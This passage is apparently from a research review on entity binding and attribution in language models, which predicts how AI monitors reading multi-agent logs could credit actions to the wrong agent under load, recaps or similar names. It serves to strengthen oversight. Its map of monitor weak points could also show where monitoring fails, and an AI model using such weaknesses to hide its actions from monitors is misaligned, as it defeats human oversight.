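Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, made a similar change at the question. They trained small networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next word is "tall". At the final name, they subtracted the average vector for the queried pair's label and added the average vector for the other pair's label. They computed these averages from half of the names and tested on the other half, so the vectors could not simply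 have carried particular names. After the change, the networks gave the other entity's attribute on 100% of trials, answering "friendly" for Bob in this example.

The text and the stored pairs were the same as before, so changing the label alone was enough to cause a misattribution. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between labels and answers, since a label could be a by-product that the network never uses. It does not show that faulty labels cause the misattributions large models make when nobody has overwritten a label, and these networks saw only two pairs at a time.

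Their reliance on labels also varied with training. When each training token was always a name or always an attribute, the shift produced the other entity's attribute only 44% of the time. When the vocabulary had five tokens, the rate was 23%. A network with no attention mechanism, trained on varied data, reached 100%. Li and Webb conclude that varied data matters more than architecture. If that holds at scale, commercial models probably also have something like binding IDs, because their training data is extremely varied.

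### Positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval

In this research, "position" can mean a word's place in the text, such as the fourteenth token, or a pair's place among the pairs, such as the second. Feng and Steinhardt showed that models don't rely on a word's place in the text. But the models' labels do follow the order of the pairs, and many researchers came to think that models retrieve everything by that order. Most of the evidence came from texts with two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested texts with up to 20 pairs and found that models combine three methods.

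In *positional retrieval*, the model finds that "pie" is in the second pair and fetches the person from the second pair. In *lexical retrieval*, it uses the word "pie" itself to fetch the person from the pair that contains it. In *reflexive retrieval*, it uses a pointer that starts at "Ann" and leads straight back to "Ann". The model copies this pointer to "pie" while reading and follows it when the question repeats "pie".

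The reflexive method is necessary because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Lexical retrieval works for "What does Ann love?", because the activation at "pie" can include a record of Ann, but it fails for "Who loves pie?", because "Ann" comes before "pie" in the text and so its activation has no record of pie.

In ordinary text all three methods point to the same answer, so the researchers built pairs of texts that would make them disagree.

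| | Original text | Donor text |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second pair | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Third pair | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Fourth pair | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

The researchers copied the last token's activation from the donor run into the original run, just before the point where the model retrieves its answer. The model then had to use a reference formed in the donor text to look something up in the original text.

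| If the copied activation refers to | Method | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| The second pair | Positional | jam |
| The pair containing Ann | Lexical | ale |
| The word "pie" | Reflexive | pie |
| Nothing the model uses | None | tea |

A reflexive pointer to "pie" and the finished answer "pie" would give the same result in this test. To tell them apart, the researchers replaced "pie" in the donor text with "cod", which the original text didn't contain. Copying the activation at the same layer no longer produced the donor's answer, but copying it one layer later did. The activation at the earlier layer therefore held a pointer, which had nothing to refer to in a text without "cod".

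Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the main experiment on nine open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The ten tasks covered subjects such as people putting objects in rooms, musicians playing instruments and entries in a Python dictionary. The researchers tested two models on all ten tasks and the other seven on two.

With 20 groups of entities, positional retrieval controlled the answer when the copied activation referred to the first or last group. For groups in the middle, it explained only about 20% of answers, and lexical and reflexive retrieval had more influence. Models relied mainly on reflexive retrieval when the answer was the first item in its group, as with "Who loves pie?", and mainly on lexical retrieval when it was the last. Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three methods exactly but clustered around the group that positional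 retrieval pointed to. If the activation referred to the ninth group, for example, the model might answer from the eighth or tenth.

The researchers summarised this in a formula for the score that a model gives to group i:

Yᵢ = w₁·N(i; P, σ²) + w₂·[i = L] + w₃·[i = R].

P, L and R are the groups that positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval point to. In the four-pair example, they are groups 2, 1 and 3. N is a bell curve centred on P, and each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The lexical and reflexive terms each add to one group only, while the positional term spreads over several, and its width σ is greatest towards the middle of the list. The formula's predictions scored about 0.95 against the answers of Gemma 2 2B, where 1 means a perfect match. Positional retrieval with no spread scored 0.44, worse than the 0.5 from treating every group as equally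 likely.

The nearby answers come from an experiment that forced the three methods to disagree, so they don't show what errors a model would make on its own. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional reference agree with the lexical or reflexive one, the model consistently gave the right answer. The blurred positional signal should therefore cause errors only when the other two signals are weak.

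Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, found some of the same structure using a different technique. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, they examined individual attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to draw on. When the text described nine objects in nine boxes, the heads used separate signals for each object-box pair's position in the order and for the object's identity. Changing either signal moved some of the attention to a different box, and changing both moved most of it. They did not look for the reflexive method.

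#### More entities or more text?

A text with 20 groups is also longer than one with five, so length alone might have blurred the positional signal. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues took texts with 3 to 19 groups and padded them to the length of a 20-group text with sentences that mentioned no new entities. If length were responsible, the padded texts would have given the same results as the 20-group texts, but each gave nearly the same results as its unpadded version. The number of entities therefore mattered more than the amount of text.

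Text length has some effect. In a separate test, the researchers put up to 500 tokens of filler between neighbouring groups. The pattern still held when the text was ten times longer. By 10,000 tokens of filler, however, lexical retrieval had weakened, and positional information had almost vanished for the first half of the groups, except the very first one. Tool outputs in a log could act as such filler, and they often mention entities of their own.

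### Several properties for each entity

Each agent in a log does more than one thing, so a single label for each pair isn't enough. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts of several sentences in which each entity has several properties. In one, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. They found that in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, the activation for each property encodes two numbers, one for the entity and one for the relation, both numbered in the order the text introduces them. "Berlin" would be in cell (2, 2), for the second person and the second relation.

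When the researchers moved an activation from one cell towards another, the score of the original answer fell and that of the answer in the new cell rose. Exchanging binding IDs had a similar effect. The grid also remained when they shuffled the order of later mentions. This suggests that the numbers depend more on when the text first introduces an entity or relation than on where each sentence falls.

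Relations with similar meanings had similar representations. "Works as" and "serves as" were close together, and "hates being" was further away. In a log, "opened the file" and "read the file" might be similarly close.

### Predictions for a transcript

None of these experiments used a multi-agent transcript, so applying their findings to monitors is a prediction. Most used short template sentences with single-token names and properties, and all of the language models were open ones that outsiders can examine. Even a modest departure from the templates can matter. When Feng and Steinhardt took labels from a task whose properties were several tokens long and used them in the capitals task with three pairs, accuracy was 47%, compared with 88% with the task's own labels and 33% by chance. In a transcript, a single tool call can be hundreds of tokens long. Facts in the templates also rarely change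 once stated, although *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) covers a single swap of objects between boxes.

The experiments also measured immediate answers. A monitor can instead quote the relevant line before it names an agent, which would put the name and the action next to each other and make the lookup much easier.

#### Which agents should a monitor confuse?

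Because the positional signal is blurred, we would expect a monitor to confuse agents that are next to each other in order. This should happen mostly in the middle of a log with many agents, and rarely with the first or last agent.

In a log, "neighbours" could mean agents introduced next to each other or agents who act one after the other. In the templates, each person usually appears once, so the two orders match, but agents in a log act repeatedly. Suppose a log introduces eight agents, A to H, and B later acts immediately after G. If the monitor misattributes B's action, it should credit G if it numbers events, but A or C if it numbers agents by first appearance, as Dai and colleagues' results suggest. A test could distinguish these by varying who acts next to whom while keeping the order of introduction fixed.

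In the payroll log, both versions predict that a monitor would credit the Reviewer's email to the Coder, because the Coder is next to the Reviewer both in the Planner's first line and in the order of events. But with only three agents, the positional signal should be sharp enough to make this mistake rare.

The most direct check on the neighbour prediction does not support it. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models lists that assigned a task to each entity, followed by 256 tokens of unrelated filler and a question about one entity. They examined the mistakes seven open models made with their activations unmodified. An entity's place in the list helped predict whether a model would answer wrongly, with scores from 0.59 to 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But the wrong answer belonged to a neighbour no more often than chance, and sometimes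 less.

This doesn't refute Gur-Arieh and colleagues, whose formula combines three methods and predicts which answer a model gives. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested only position, and they say the two settings are not directly comparable. Their models also did best on early items and showed no recovery at the end of the list, possibly because of the filler. But Ravulapalli and Chadha measured the mistakes that models make unaided, which are the ones that matter for a monitor. The prediction that position affects how often a monitor errs is therefore better supported than the prediction that the monitor will blame a neighbouring agent.

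#### Why distinctive names and actions should help

Lexical retrieval depends on the identity of the name in the question. Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed this cue by copying in a reference to a name that the original text did not contain. The model then relied on the blurred positional signal, and its answers scattered around the correct position. Similar names, such as "Coder 1" and "Coder 2", might cause a milder form of this error, because the model would have to rely more on order. Distinctive names should therefore help most in the middle of a long log. None of these researchers varied how similar the names were, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

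Distinctive actions should help for a related reason. To answer "Who emailed the vendor?", a model has to start from the action and work back to the agent. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' texts, every property belonged to only one entity, so the word in the question always matched a single group. Logs contain many repeated actions. If four Coders each open a file, "opened a file" matches all four, and only a detail such as the file's name singles one out. Dai and colleagues' finding about similar relations suggests that near-synonyms could cause the same problem. Developers could make similar actions easier to tell apart by logging the exact file, recipient or command each time.

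A monitor's accuracy may also depend on whether a question asks for the action or the agent. In a log line, the agent's name usually comes before the action, so answering "What did the Reviewer do?" would rely mostly on lexical retrieval, and answering "Who emailed the vendor?" mostly on reflexive retrieval. A monitor could do well on one kind of question and badly on the other, so a test should include both.

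#### Wrong entry or wrong link

These mechanisms allow both errors that Donk distinguished. A blurred positional signal could send a monitor to the wrong line, and mismatched labels could attach the wrong action to the right agent's line. Ravulapalli and Chadha show mathematically that researchers can't tell from a model's accuracy whether it failed to keep a link or kept it but failed to retrieve it, because either failure could produce the same scores.

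Researchers who can read a model's activations have a better chance of telling storage errors from lookup errors. Dai and colleagues used short texts about a nurse and a CEO, and identified which person a property belonged to from the model's activation at that property. They were right about 95% of the time, and almost as often when the text paired "CEO" with "female" against the stereotype. If a similar method worked on a monitor with open weights, it could show whether the monitor had stored the email under the Coder or had stored it correctly and then looked up the wrong agent.

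## How load changes the errors

Most of the texts in those binding experiments held two or three pairs, and few held more than 20. Other researchers have made texts harder to follow by adding items, making the items more alike, mixing up their order, changing the same value repeatedly or giving the model a second task. Each of these loads lowers accuracy in at least some tasks, but lower accuracy doesn't by itself show misattribution. Few of the researchers sorted the wrong answers by type, and those who did often used materials that made it hard for a model to name the wrong entity.

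### More items

Ravulapalli and Chadha used lists of K entity-task pairs to measure how many pairs a model can keep apart. The model's answer is whichever of 25 possible tasks it rates most likely, so random guessing is right 4% of the time. A model that remembered which tasks were on the list but not which entity each belonged to would be right 1/K of the time, or 10% with ten pairs. The scoring does not distinguish between answering with another entity's task and answering with a task that was never on the list.

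For each model, the researchers calculated how much of its performance survives as the list grows:

r(K) = (accuracy with K pairs − 0.04) / (accuracy with one pair − 0.04).

*K₅₀* is the number of pairs at which r falls to one half. A model that is right 96% of the time with one pair reaches K₅₀ when its accuracy drops to 50%. Across 11 models from four families, none with more than 3 billion parameters, the best fit was

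K₅₀ = cN^0.82,

where N is the number of parameters and c is a constant. Doubling a model's size therefore multiplies K₅₀ by about 1.8. The fit explains 73% of the variation between models.

This trend is too uncertain to predict how a frontier model would do. The exponent could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.67 to 1.25, so going from 3 billion to a trillion parameters might multiply K₅₀ by 50 or by 1,400. A second, coarser set of measurements reaches 12 billion parameters, but it had only 24 entities to list, and three models reached that limit. In that set, training seemed to matter as much as size. The older Pythia models reached their halfway point at three to six pairs, whether they had 410 million parameters or 12 billion. For the newer Qwen2.5 models, the halfway point rose from 3 pairs at 0.5 billion parameters to at least 24 at 3 billion, then fell to 16 at 7 billion.

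The halfway point is also a generous standard for a monitor. Ravulapalli and Chadha describe each model's decline with the curve

r(K) = 1 / (1 + (K/K₅₀)^β),

where β, the steepness, ranged from about 0.5 to 1.8. Take a model with a K₅₀ of 20 and a steepness of 1. On this curve it has already lost a tenth of its performance between two and three pairs. A capacity of "20 pairs" would be a poor reason to trust it with a log of ten agents.

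The number of items does much less harm when the extra ones are easy to ignore. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, introduced CogLoadBench, a benchmark that keeps a problem fixed and changes only how the prompt presents it. They ran five open models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on 200 base problems per condition. The problems came in three types:

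- Mathematics: a short story of gains and losses, such as Julia's changing stock of scones, that ends in a number.
- Context chains: five steps in which one invented substance turns into another, and the model must trace the last back to the first.
- Analogies: pairs of words with codes attached, from which the model must work out a rule and apply it to a new pair.

Surrounding a problem with 19 others lowered average accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points in both mathematics and context chains, and surrounding it with 49 lowered accuracy by about 14 points in each. Accuracy on analogies fell much further, from 75.5% to 38.3% with 19 others, because each extra problem added examples of another possible rule. A log with 20 agents may therefore be nearly as easy as one with five if the other agents' actions are irrelevant to the question, but much harder if those actions look like possible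 answers.

### Similar items

Gupta and colleagues tested this directly by keeping the number of surrounding problems constant and varying how similar they were to the target problem. Similar problems shared the target's subject but needed different reasoning.

| Problem type | Dissimilar surroundings | Similar surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 87.8% | 79.7% |
| Context chains | 93.8% | 97.8% |
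| Analogies | 52.3% | 21.0% |

In the context chains, accuracy rose slightly with similarity. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the question, which names a substance that appears in only one chain, so the model can find that chain however closely the others resemble it.

The mathematics questions also identify their target, but less distinctively. In the published example, the target problem is about Julia's scones and the similar one is about Julia's cookies, so only "scones" distinguishes them. The dissimilar one is about Gavin's catches. This gives some support to the earlier prediction that distinctive names help a model find the right entry, but the similar problems also shared the target's subject, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of names. The drop also varied by model, from 1.5 points for the largest to 15.5 for Llama 3.1 8B.

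If a log has only one Reviewer, "What did the Reviewer send?" resembles a question about a context chain. "What did Coder 2 open?" is more like the question about Julia's scones, because four other Coders may also have opened files.

### Mixed order

Gupta and colleagues found that mixing up the lines of the prompt hurt performance most in mathematics. They compared three arrangements of the same lines, with ten problems per prompt for mathematics and context chains and five for analogies.

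| Problem type | In order | Shuffled within each problem | Shuffled across problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 89.5% | 76.3% | 55.1% |
| Context chains | 97.9% | 95.4% | 83.7% |
| Analogies | 49.7% | 29.0% | 18.5% |

Even Qwen3 14B, which solved 98% of the mathematics problems when the lines were in order, solved 65% when lines from different problems were mixed. Each line kept its label, such as 2.3 for step 3 of problem 2, so a reader could still have sorted the lines.

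This condition most resembles a multi-agent log, where agents' actions alternate and each line names its agent. It is harsher than a log in one respect, because a log keeps each agent's own actions in order. Comparing the last two columns gives a closer estimate of the effect of mixing alone, which is a drop of 21 points in mathematics and 12 in context chains.

The mathematics problems could show whether the errors were misattributions, but Gupta and colleagues report only accuracy. Julia's story is a series of additions and subtractions, so the order of the lines doesn't affect the total. She starts with 195 scones, gives away 35, gets back 23 and loses 5, which leaves 178. A model that overlooked the last loss, an omission, would answer 183. A model that credited Julia with the 74 catches that Gavin earned, a misattribution, would answer 252. Anyone with the saved answers could count how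 often each mistake occurred.

### A second task

In the vision experiments, a second task kept people from attending to each letter in turn. Gupta and colleagues gave their models one of three extra tasks: remembering three words, counting how often "the" appeared, or multiplying 34 by 26. The effects were small. No extra task lowered average accuracy by more than 6.5 points in any problem type, and the largest drop in context chains was 2.9 points. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in mathematics rose from 58.5% to 73% when it also had to remember three words, so some of the differences probably reflect the wording of the prompt more than the extra load.

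These jobs had nothing to do with the other items in the text. The researchers also used real documents to test a second task that made the model work on those other items. They took questions about legal contracts and scientific papers, and surrounded the passage that held the answer with passages from other contracts or with other papers. Two of the four models were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. The scores measure how much the wording of the model's answer overlaps with that of the correct answer, with 100 as a perfect match.

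| Load added | GPT-5, contracts | Claude Sonnet 4.5, contracts | GPT-5, papers | Claude Sonnet 4.5, papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More text: from 1 to 50 contract passages, or 1 to 7 papers | 68.5 → 40.8 | 78.0 → 53.6 | 50.6 → 37.9 | 42.3 → 27.1 |
| Similar text in place of unrelated text, at the larger number | 40.8 → 29.1 | 53.6 → 40.5 | 37.9 → 33.7 | 27.1 → 23.3 |
| Extra questions about the other passages, with five in total | 59.7 → 54.6 | 71.3 → 63.1 | 42.3 → 29.0 | 29.9 → 22.0 |

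All three loads hurt both models on both kinds of document. The models lost about 2 or 3 points when the second task was to summarise the other passages, and between 5 and 13 when it was to answer questions about them. A monitor that must score every agent in a log in one pass is in the same position as a model answering those extra questions. Asking about one agent at a time would remove that load but would require more runs.

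The scores can't show whether the models took clauses from another company's contract, because answers also lose marks for quoting only half of the right clause or leaving the question blank.

### Repeated updates

A log also records changes, such as a file passing from one agent to another or the Planner revising an instruction. Psychologists distinguish two ways such changes cause mistakes: older information can get in the way of newer information (*proactive interference*), or newer information can get in the way of older information (*retroactive interference*).

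*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) measured both, extending a test from *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025). The model reads a stream of entries such as "visual art: impressionism", covering 46 categories. Each category receives between 3 and 300 values, with the categories interleaved. The model must then give either the first or the latest value of each category.

With three values per category, the average model was right about 94% of the time, whether asked for the first value or the latest. With 300, it got 25% of the first values right and only 3% of the latest. All 39 models with complete results did better on first values, the reverse of what psychologists usually find in people. Larger models were better at recalling first values, but size was almost unrelated to recall of the latest. OpenAI's o1 tied for the best score on first values and ranked 35th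 on the latest, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly the same on both.

The order of the updates also matters. Wang and Sun found that accuracy declined gradually with load when they interleaved the updates at random. When the updates came in strict sequence, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to some threshold and then collapsed.

Chattaraj and Raj also sorted the mistakes, about 15,000 of them from 54 models.

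| Wrong answer | Asked for the first value | Asked for the latest value |
|---|---|---|
| A value the same category had at another time | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| No value | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| A value from another category | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| A value that was never in the stream | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| A near match | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Models hardly ever invented a value, and they took one from the wrong category in only about 100 of 15,000 mistakes. If categories stand for agents, misattribution by monitors looks negligible at first sight.

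But the test made that mistake very easy to avoid. The question named the category, and each category had its own pool of several hundred values, all real examples of it. A model that had lost every link between categories and values could still tell that "harpsichord" is not a style of visual art. It would choose among the art styles, and a wrong choice would count as an old value. In a multi-agent transcript, the action itself rarely rules out the wrong agent, because any agent with the right tools could have opened the payroll file or emailed the vendor. The 0.6% to 0.7% figure is therefore weak evidence that monitors seldom attribute actions to the wrong agent.

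Giving an old value can also be a misattribution. Suppose a log records who is responsible for the payroll file, and responsibility passes from the Coder to the Reviewer and then to the Planner. Here the file is the category and the agents are its values. A monitor that gives an old value when asked who is responsible now will wrongly hold the Coder or the Reviewer responsible. Giving an old value was the most common mistake in the table when models were asked for the latest one.

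The mistakes also come without warning. According to Chattaraj and Raj, more than 97% of them carried no sign of uncertainty.

#### When the values could belong to anyone

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results. In 1,200 invented dialogues, a user keeps changing preferences for meals, music and ways of learning, and the model must give the current value of one of them. Qwen2.5 7B answered 589 times with an old value of the right preference and 76 times with a value of a different preference, such as "pescatarian" for the user's favourite genre of music. These 76 answers make up about a tenth of its mistakes, even though each value still fitted only one category.

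The mix of errors depended on what came just before the question. When the user had changed another preference two turns earlier and had not repeated an old value nearby, 16.5% of answers came from the other preference and 16.0% were old values. When the user mentioned an old value again near the end, 75.5% to 94.5% of answers were old values. That mention was ambiguous, since a user who says they are "still thinking about" a vegan diet might be changing back. Wording that marked the old value as history cut the rate to 25.5%. Agents often recap earlier steps, so a late recap in a log might lead a monitor to an outdated answer in the same way.

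In a separate control, Guo and colleagues updated several independent variables side by side, and values hardly ever leaked from one to another. But they also ran a task from RULER, a public long-text benchmark, in which a model follows a chain of variable assignments among several similar chains. There, 99.5% of the failed answers included something from a different chain. That figure exaggerates the problem, because each answer lists several variables and one stray entry is enough to count. Still, the result shows that models can go from rarely to routinely taking material from the wrong item when the items are interchangeable.

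More capable models can mostly keep track of simple updates. With 256 old values in the text and a short stretch of reasoning, GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. To make newer models fail, Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that move parcels among 16 slots. Each operation rotates the contents of two, three or four slots, and operations marked as aborted or as tests don't count. When asked which parcel a given slot held at the end, GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 9 of 40 logs and Claude Opus 4.8 on 18. Opus ran out of output space on nine others. Both models were right every time when the prompt stated the final contents of the slots.

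Here any parcel could be in any slot, just as any agent could have taken any action. Guo and colleagues classify all 13 of Opus's wrong answers as old occupants of the slot, but each could equally be a misattribution, in which Opus named a parcel from another slot. The operations only move parcels around, so a parcel that isn't in the slot in question must be in another one. After 2,048 operations, almost every parcel will also have passed through every slot. A wrong answer can therefore be both an old occupant and a misattribution, so the design can't be used to distinguish the two errors.

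One of these failures does show how such a mistake can start. Opus worked backwards from the end of a log and correctly traced a parcel through 210 moves. At the next move it picked the wrong slot and began tracing a different parcel, so its answer would have been wrong even if every later step had been correct. A monitor that traces an instruction back through many handoffs could make the same mistake.

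### Lost or misread

When a model under load gives the wrong answer, it may have lost the right one or failed to use it. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested this with the *n-back* task, a standard test of human memory. The model reads a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. Some letters are *lures*, which match a letter at the wrong distance, such as three places back when N is two. A lure resembles an action that is in the log but that a neighbouring agent took.

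Gong tested 15 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. When asked whether a letter matched the one two places back, the typical model wrongly accepted 79% of letters whose match was one place off, but only 4% of other non-matching letters. The models had evidently detected the repeated letter but got its position wrong.

Yet their activations still encoded the position. Gong trained a simple classifier, a *probe*, to tell true matches from lures using those activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 1.00 for the typical model at two places back, while the model's own answers scored 0.63. The probe also correctly identified 95% of the lures that the model had wrongly labeled as matches.

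Gong then compared two ways of repairing the models. The first sharpened their attention so that it fell on fewer letters. The second left attention alone and removed half of the information about which letter stood at each irrelevant position. Gong measured the results with d′, which is 0 when a model can't distinguish matches from non-matches and rises as it separates them better. Sharpening attention raised d′ by about 0.05. Removing information about the irrelevant letters raised it by 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 cases. This second repair raised Qwen2.5 14B's d′ at three places back from 1.60 to 3.38, which is higher than the unrepaired model's d′ at two places back.

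A formula shows why the second repair does more. If α is the share of competing content removed, then

d′ = (S + (1 − α)β) / √((1 − α)²σ_D² + σ_z²).

S is the signal from the correct letter. β is the bias that the other letters introduce, and it is negative when lures push the model towards saying "match". σ_D is the noise from those letters, and σ_z is all other noise. Raising α shrinks both β and σ_D, wherever in the model they arose. Sharpening a few attention heads removes only the competing content that came in through those heads. In practice, removing half of the competing content worked better than removing all of it, although the formula implies that removing all of it should help most.

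When a model missed a true match, its main heads had usually attended to the correct letter, but when it wrongly accepted a lure, a neighbouring line received more attention than the correct one at least 91% of the time. Those heads seem to attend to the same letter wherever it appears, and the model then fails to use its information about the letter's position. In Donk's terms, this would be selecting the wrong item even though the information needed to reject it was available.

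Guo and colleagues found a similar result for updates. Their probe gave the current value an average probability of 85% when Qwen2.5 7B answered with an old value, and 86.5% when the model answered with a value from a different preference. In a control with shuffled labels, the probability was about 3% to 6%. The probe could therefore usually recover the right answer even when the model made the mistakes that most resemble misattribution. This shows that the information was present, but not that the model could have used it unaided. All of these measurements come from fairly small open models.

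If the right answer is usually present, reducing the competition should help more than giving the model a larger memory. The repairs in these experiments relied on already knowing the answer. Gong had to spare the correct letter, and Guo and colleagues used a program to find the current value before steering attention towards it. But a monitor's operator can reduce the competition without knowing the answer, by showing the model only the lines of the agent being asked about, much as Meridian Labs' guide separates the agents' conversations. For a question like "Who emailed the vendor?", where the agent is unknown, the operator would have to ask about each agent in turn.

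## Tests of entity tracking and of who said what

Several benchmarks require a model to keep entities apart, either by tracking where objects or people end up after changing places or by identifying who held which view in a group conversation. These tasks are closer to a monitor's work than the lists and value streams used to study load. However, most published results are accuracy scores, and a wrong answer can have several causes besides misattribution.

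### People who swap and objects that move

Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tested models on two kinds of swap. In the first, one person has an apple, another has a banana and a third has nothing. They swap what they hold, two at a time, and the model must say what one of them ends up with. If Ann starts with the apple and Bob with the banana, and Ann swaps with Bob and then Bob swaps with Cal, Cal now has the apple. In the second, three people stand in a line and pairs of them change places. The model must say whether one person is now to the left or right of another.

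The researchers generated 50 sequences of ten swaps for each experiment and measured accuracy after every swap. These are some of the results for people in a line, where guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | No swaps | 1 swap | 2 swaps | 3 swaps | 10 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 54% | 48% | 39% | 53% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 82% | 54% | 34% | 52% |
| Llama 3 70B, writing out its steps | 96% | 86% | 88% | 80% | 84% |
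| GPT-4o | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When people swapped the items they held, Llama 3 70B's accuracy was still 100% after one swap but fell to 58% after two and 38% after three, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

These failures come from an older generation of models. GPT-4o already handled the line of people almost perfectly, and Guo and colleagues needed far longer sequences to make newer models fail often. A strong current model should have little difficulty tracking a short chain of handoffs between three agents.

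Rezaee and colleagues report accuracy and don't sort the wrong answers, but the held-item test allows a rough estimate of misattribution. It has three people and three possible answers, so every wrong answer names an item that another person is holding. The error rate is therefore also a misattribution rate, but guessing inflates it, because a model that had lost track completely would still name another person's item two times in three. As in Guo and colleagues' parcel logs, a wrong answer can also be one that was correct earlier.

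The researchers included a baseline that ignores every swap and answers from the opening description. For people in a line, it scored between 39% and 61% once the swaps began. Guessing would score about the same, so comparing a model with this baseline can't show whether the model overlooked the swaps or guessed. For the held items, adding an option that nobody holds, such as a pear, would help separate guessing from confusion between people, as the absent colours did in Treisman and Schmidt's experiments.

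#### Updating while reading, or only when asked

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied a similar task with seven boxes. In their sample item, the apple starts in Box 0, the peach in Box 1, and the clock and the jar in Box 2, and each of the other boxes holds one object. A watch then goes into Box 1, the jar comes out of Box 2, and the apple moves from Box 0 to Box 1. The model must list the contents of Box 1, which are the peach, the watch and the apple.

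The researchers tested whether a model updates the contents of each box as it reads. They studied Gemma 2 2B, CodeLlama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B, and their main results come from CodeLlama. They trained probes on CodeLlama's activation at the last token before the answer. One set of probes predicted which box each object was in. For objects mentioned in the text, these were right less than 30% of the time (chance was about 12%). Another set predicted whether an object was in the box named in the question, and these were right nearly 90% of the time (chance was 50%). At that token, the model evidently had the contents of the named box available, but not those of the others.

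Tang and colleagues also looked for updated contents in the sentences that described each change, and for earlier states of the box in earlier layers, but found neither. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant information all at once when the question names a box. If monitors work the same way, a monitor has to reconstruct who did what for each question, unless it has written a running account while reading the log. Writing out its steps raised Llama 3 70B's score after ten swaps from 52% to 84%, which suggests that such an account can help a great deal.

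Gathering lines is easier when each line names the object, as "Move the apple" does. Tang and colleagues suspect that such explicit mentions make models less likely to track changes step by step. "Ann and Bob swap" mentions no object, so a model has to work through the swaps in order. In a log, "the Coder hands the October payroll task to the Reviewer" should therefore be easier to trace than "the Coder hands over to the Reviewer".

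Models are weak at tracking removals. According to Tang and colleagues, the models mark a removed object with a tag that suppresses its name whichever box the question is about. The researchers predicted failures from this shortcut, confirmed them, and partly repaired them by cancelling the tag. A comparable case in a log would be the Planner withdrawing the Coder's access to the payroll file while the Reviewer keeps access. A monitor with the same shortcut might misattribute the withdrawal by reporting that the Reviewer had lost access too. No experiment described here has tested that case.

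A wrong answer about a box could name an object from another box, name one that had been removed, or leave one out. Only the first is clearly a misattribution. In their main analyses, Tang and colleagues explain the mechanism but do not count these errors. Their texts always had seven boxes, and Rezaee and colleagues' main tests always had three people, so the results show the effect of more changes but not of more entities.

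### Who held which view

*SocialMemBench* (Owolabi, 2026) tests attribution in group chats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the chats for 43 invented groups of friends, relatives, neighbours and hobbyists, with 4 to 30 members each. Of the 1,031 questions, 80 ask who expressed a particular view. In the chats for these questions, two people make similar remarks on related topics in different voices. One question asks which member of a photography group thinks that intention matters more than the number of shots. The questions are multiple choice, and Owolabi excluded those that a keyword search could answer.

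With the whole chat in its input, GPT-4o-mini answered 75% of the attribution questions correctly. Owolabi also tested four memory frameworks, programs that read a conversation once, store facts from it and later supply those facts to a model. GPT-4o-mini scored from 25% to 46% when it used these frameworks.

Most of that gap comes from what the frameworks stored. Owolabi reports that several of them turn "Sarah said X about Mike" into a fact about Sarah or about the group. One framework, Mem0, at first stored statements as "User likes X", without a name, because of a set-up fault that Owolabi had to correct. A trial system called Subject-Mem, which files each fact under the person it concerns, raised the score to 78%. Searching the original messages, with the speakers' names still attached, gave 82%. The test had only 80 questions, so the scores of 75%, 78% and 82% are too close to rank.

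These storage failures matter for a monitor that works from summaries or notes. A monitor that reads a log directly is more like the model given the full chat, which can still choose the wrong person even though the chat includes the speaker's name.

Even for the model with the full chat, the 25% error rate is only an upper limit on misattribution. GPT-4o-mini may have chosen the person who made the similar remark, chosen another member, or failed to give a usable answer, and Owolabi does not count these separately. The released questions identify who made the similar remark, so a rerun could show how often models choose that person. If they chose that person much more often than other wrong members, guessing would be a poor explanation.

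With the full chat, GPT-4o-mini scored lowest on mid-sized groups. Across all nine types of question, it scored 0.476 for groups of 4 to 6 people, 0.258 for 8 to 10 and 0.395 for 15 to 30. The larger groups also had longer chats, which Owolabi thinks gave the model more supporting evidence. These scores combine attribution with memory for preferences, relationships and changes of mind, so we can't tell from them whether a model confuses more speakers as a group grows.

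#### Newer models and speaker-indexed memory

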